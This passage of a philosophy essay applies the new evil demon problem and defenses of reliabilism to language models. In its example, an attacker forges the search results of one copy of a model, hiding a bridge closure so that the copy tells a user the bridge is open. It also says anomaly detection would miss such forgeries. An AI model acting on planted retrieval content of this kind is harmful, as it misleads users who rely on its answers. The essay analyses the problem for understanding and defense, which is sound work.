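BonJour's cases are meant to show that reliability is not enough for justification, and the new evil demon problem, which Cohen raised in 1984, is meant to show that it is not necessary either. *Epistemic justification in (Hu)man and Machine* illustrates the problem with Anna, who has exactly the same experiences and beliefs as you. You live in an ordinary world, but a demon invents everything Anna experiences. Nearly all her beliefs about her surroundings are false, so her processes are unreliable and reliabilism seems to imply that her beliefs are unjustified. Yet she responds to her experience exactly as you do, and many people think her beliefs are as justified as yours.

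An experimenter can do something close to this with a model by giving two copies of it the same question and the same search results. The first copy's results come from real web pages, while an attacker has forged the second copy's to hide a change in the facts. For example, both copies read that a bridge is open and tell the user so, but in the second case the bridge has closed and the attacker has replaced the closure notice with the old page. The computations are identical, but the first answer is true and the second is false. If the attacker keeps doing this, only the first copy is reliable.

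The essay compares the demon's world with distributional shift, in which a model is given data unlike its training data. It mentions two similar defenses of reliabilism. Comesaña assesses a process separately for each world, so the same process can be reliable in yours and unreliable in Anna's. Jarrett Leplin assesses it under normal conditions, meaning those in which people typically use it, so failures in a demon's world don't count against it. The essay concludes that Anna's errors should not surprise us, because her world is so different from ours.

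That explains why Anna is usually wrong, but not why she seems justified. Leplin's answer does better because her processes remain reliable under normal conditions. But it needs an account of what is normal, which is still unfinished, according to the essay.

Goldman's idea of conditional reliability also helps with the two copies. They are equally good at drawing conclusions from search results when the results are true, so a developer comparing the quality of their reasoning should give them the same mark. A user deciding whether to drive to the bridge should care about the actual environment and trust only the first copy. These two judgments may be all we need to make about a model. We feel that Anna deserves credit largely because she is a person who did her best, and probably no one feels the same about the second copy. The objection still applies to the user who reads the false answer,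 who did nothing wrong and is in much the same position as Anna.

These cases also differ from the usual examples of distributional shift, such as the overturned school bus, in which the inputs change. Anna's experiences are exactly like yours, and the two copies receive the same text. The relation between the input and the facts has changed, as it did for the fraud detectors in 2020. A program that flags unusual inputs might catch the overturned bus, but it would miss the forged page because the page looks normal. Detecting the forgery takes a source that the attacker doesn't control, such as a camera on the bridge.
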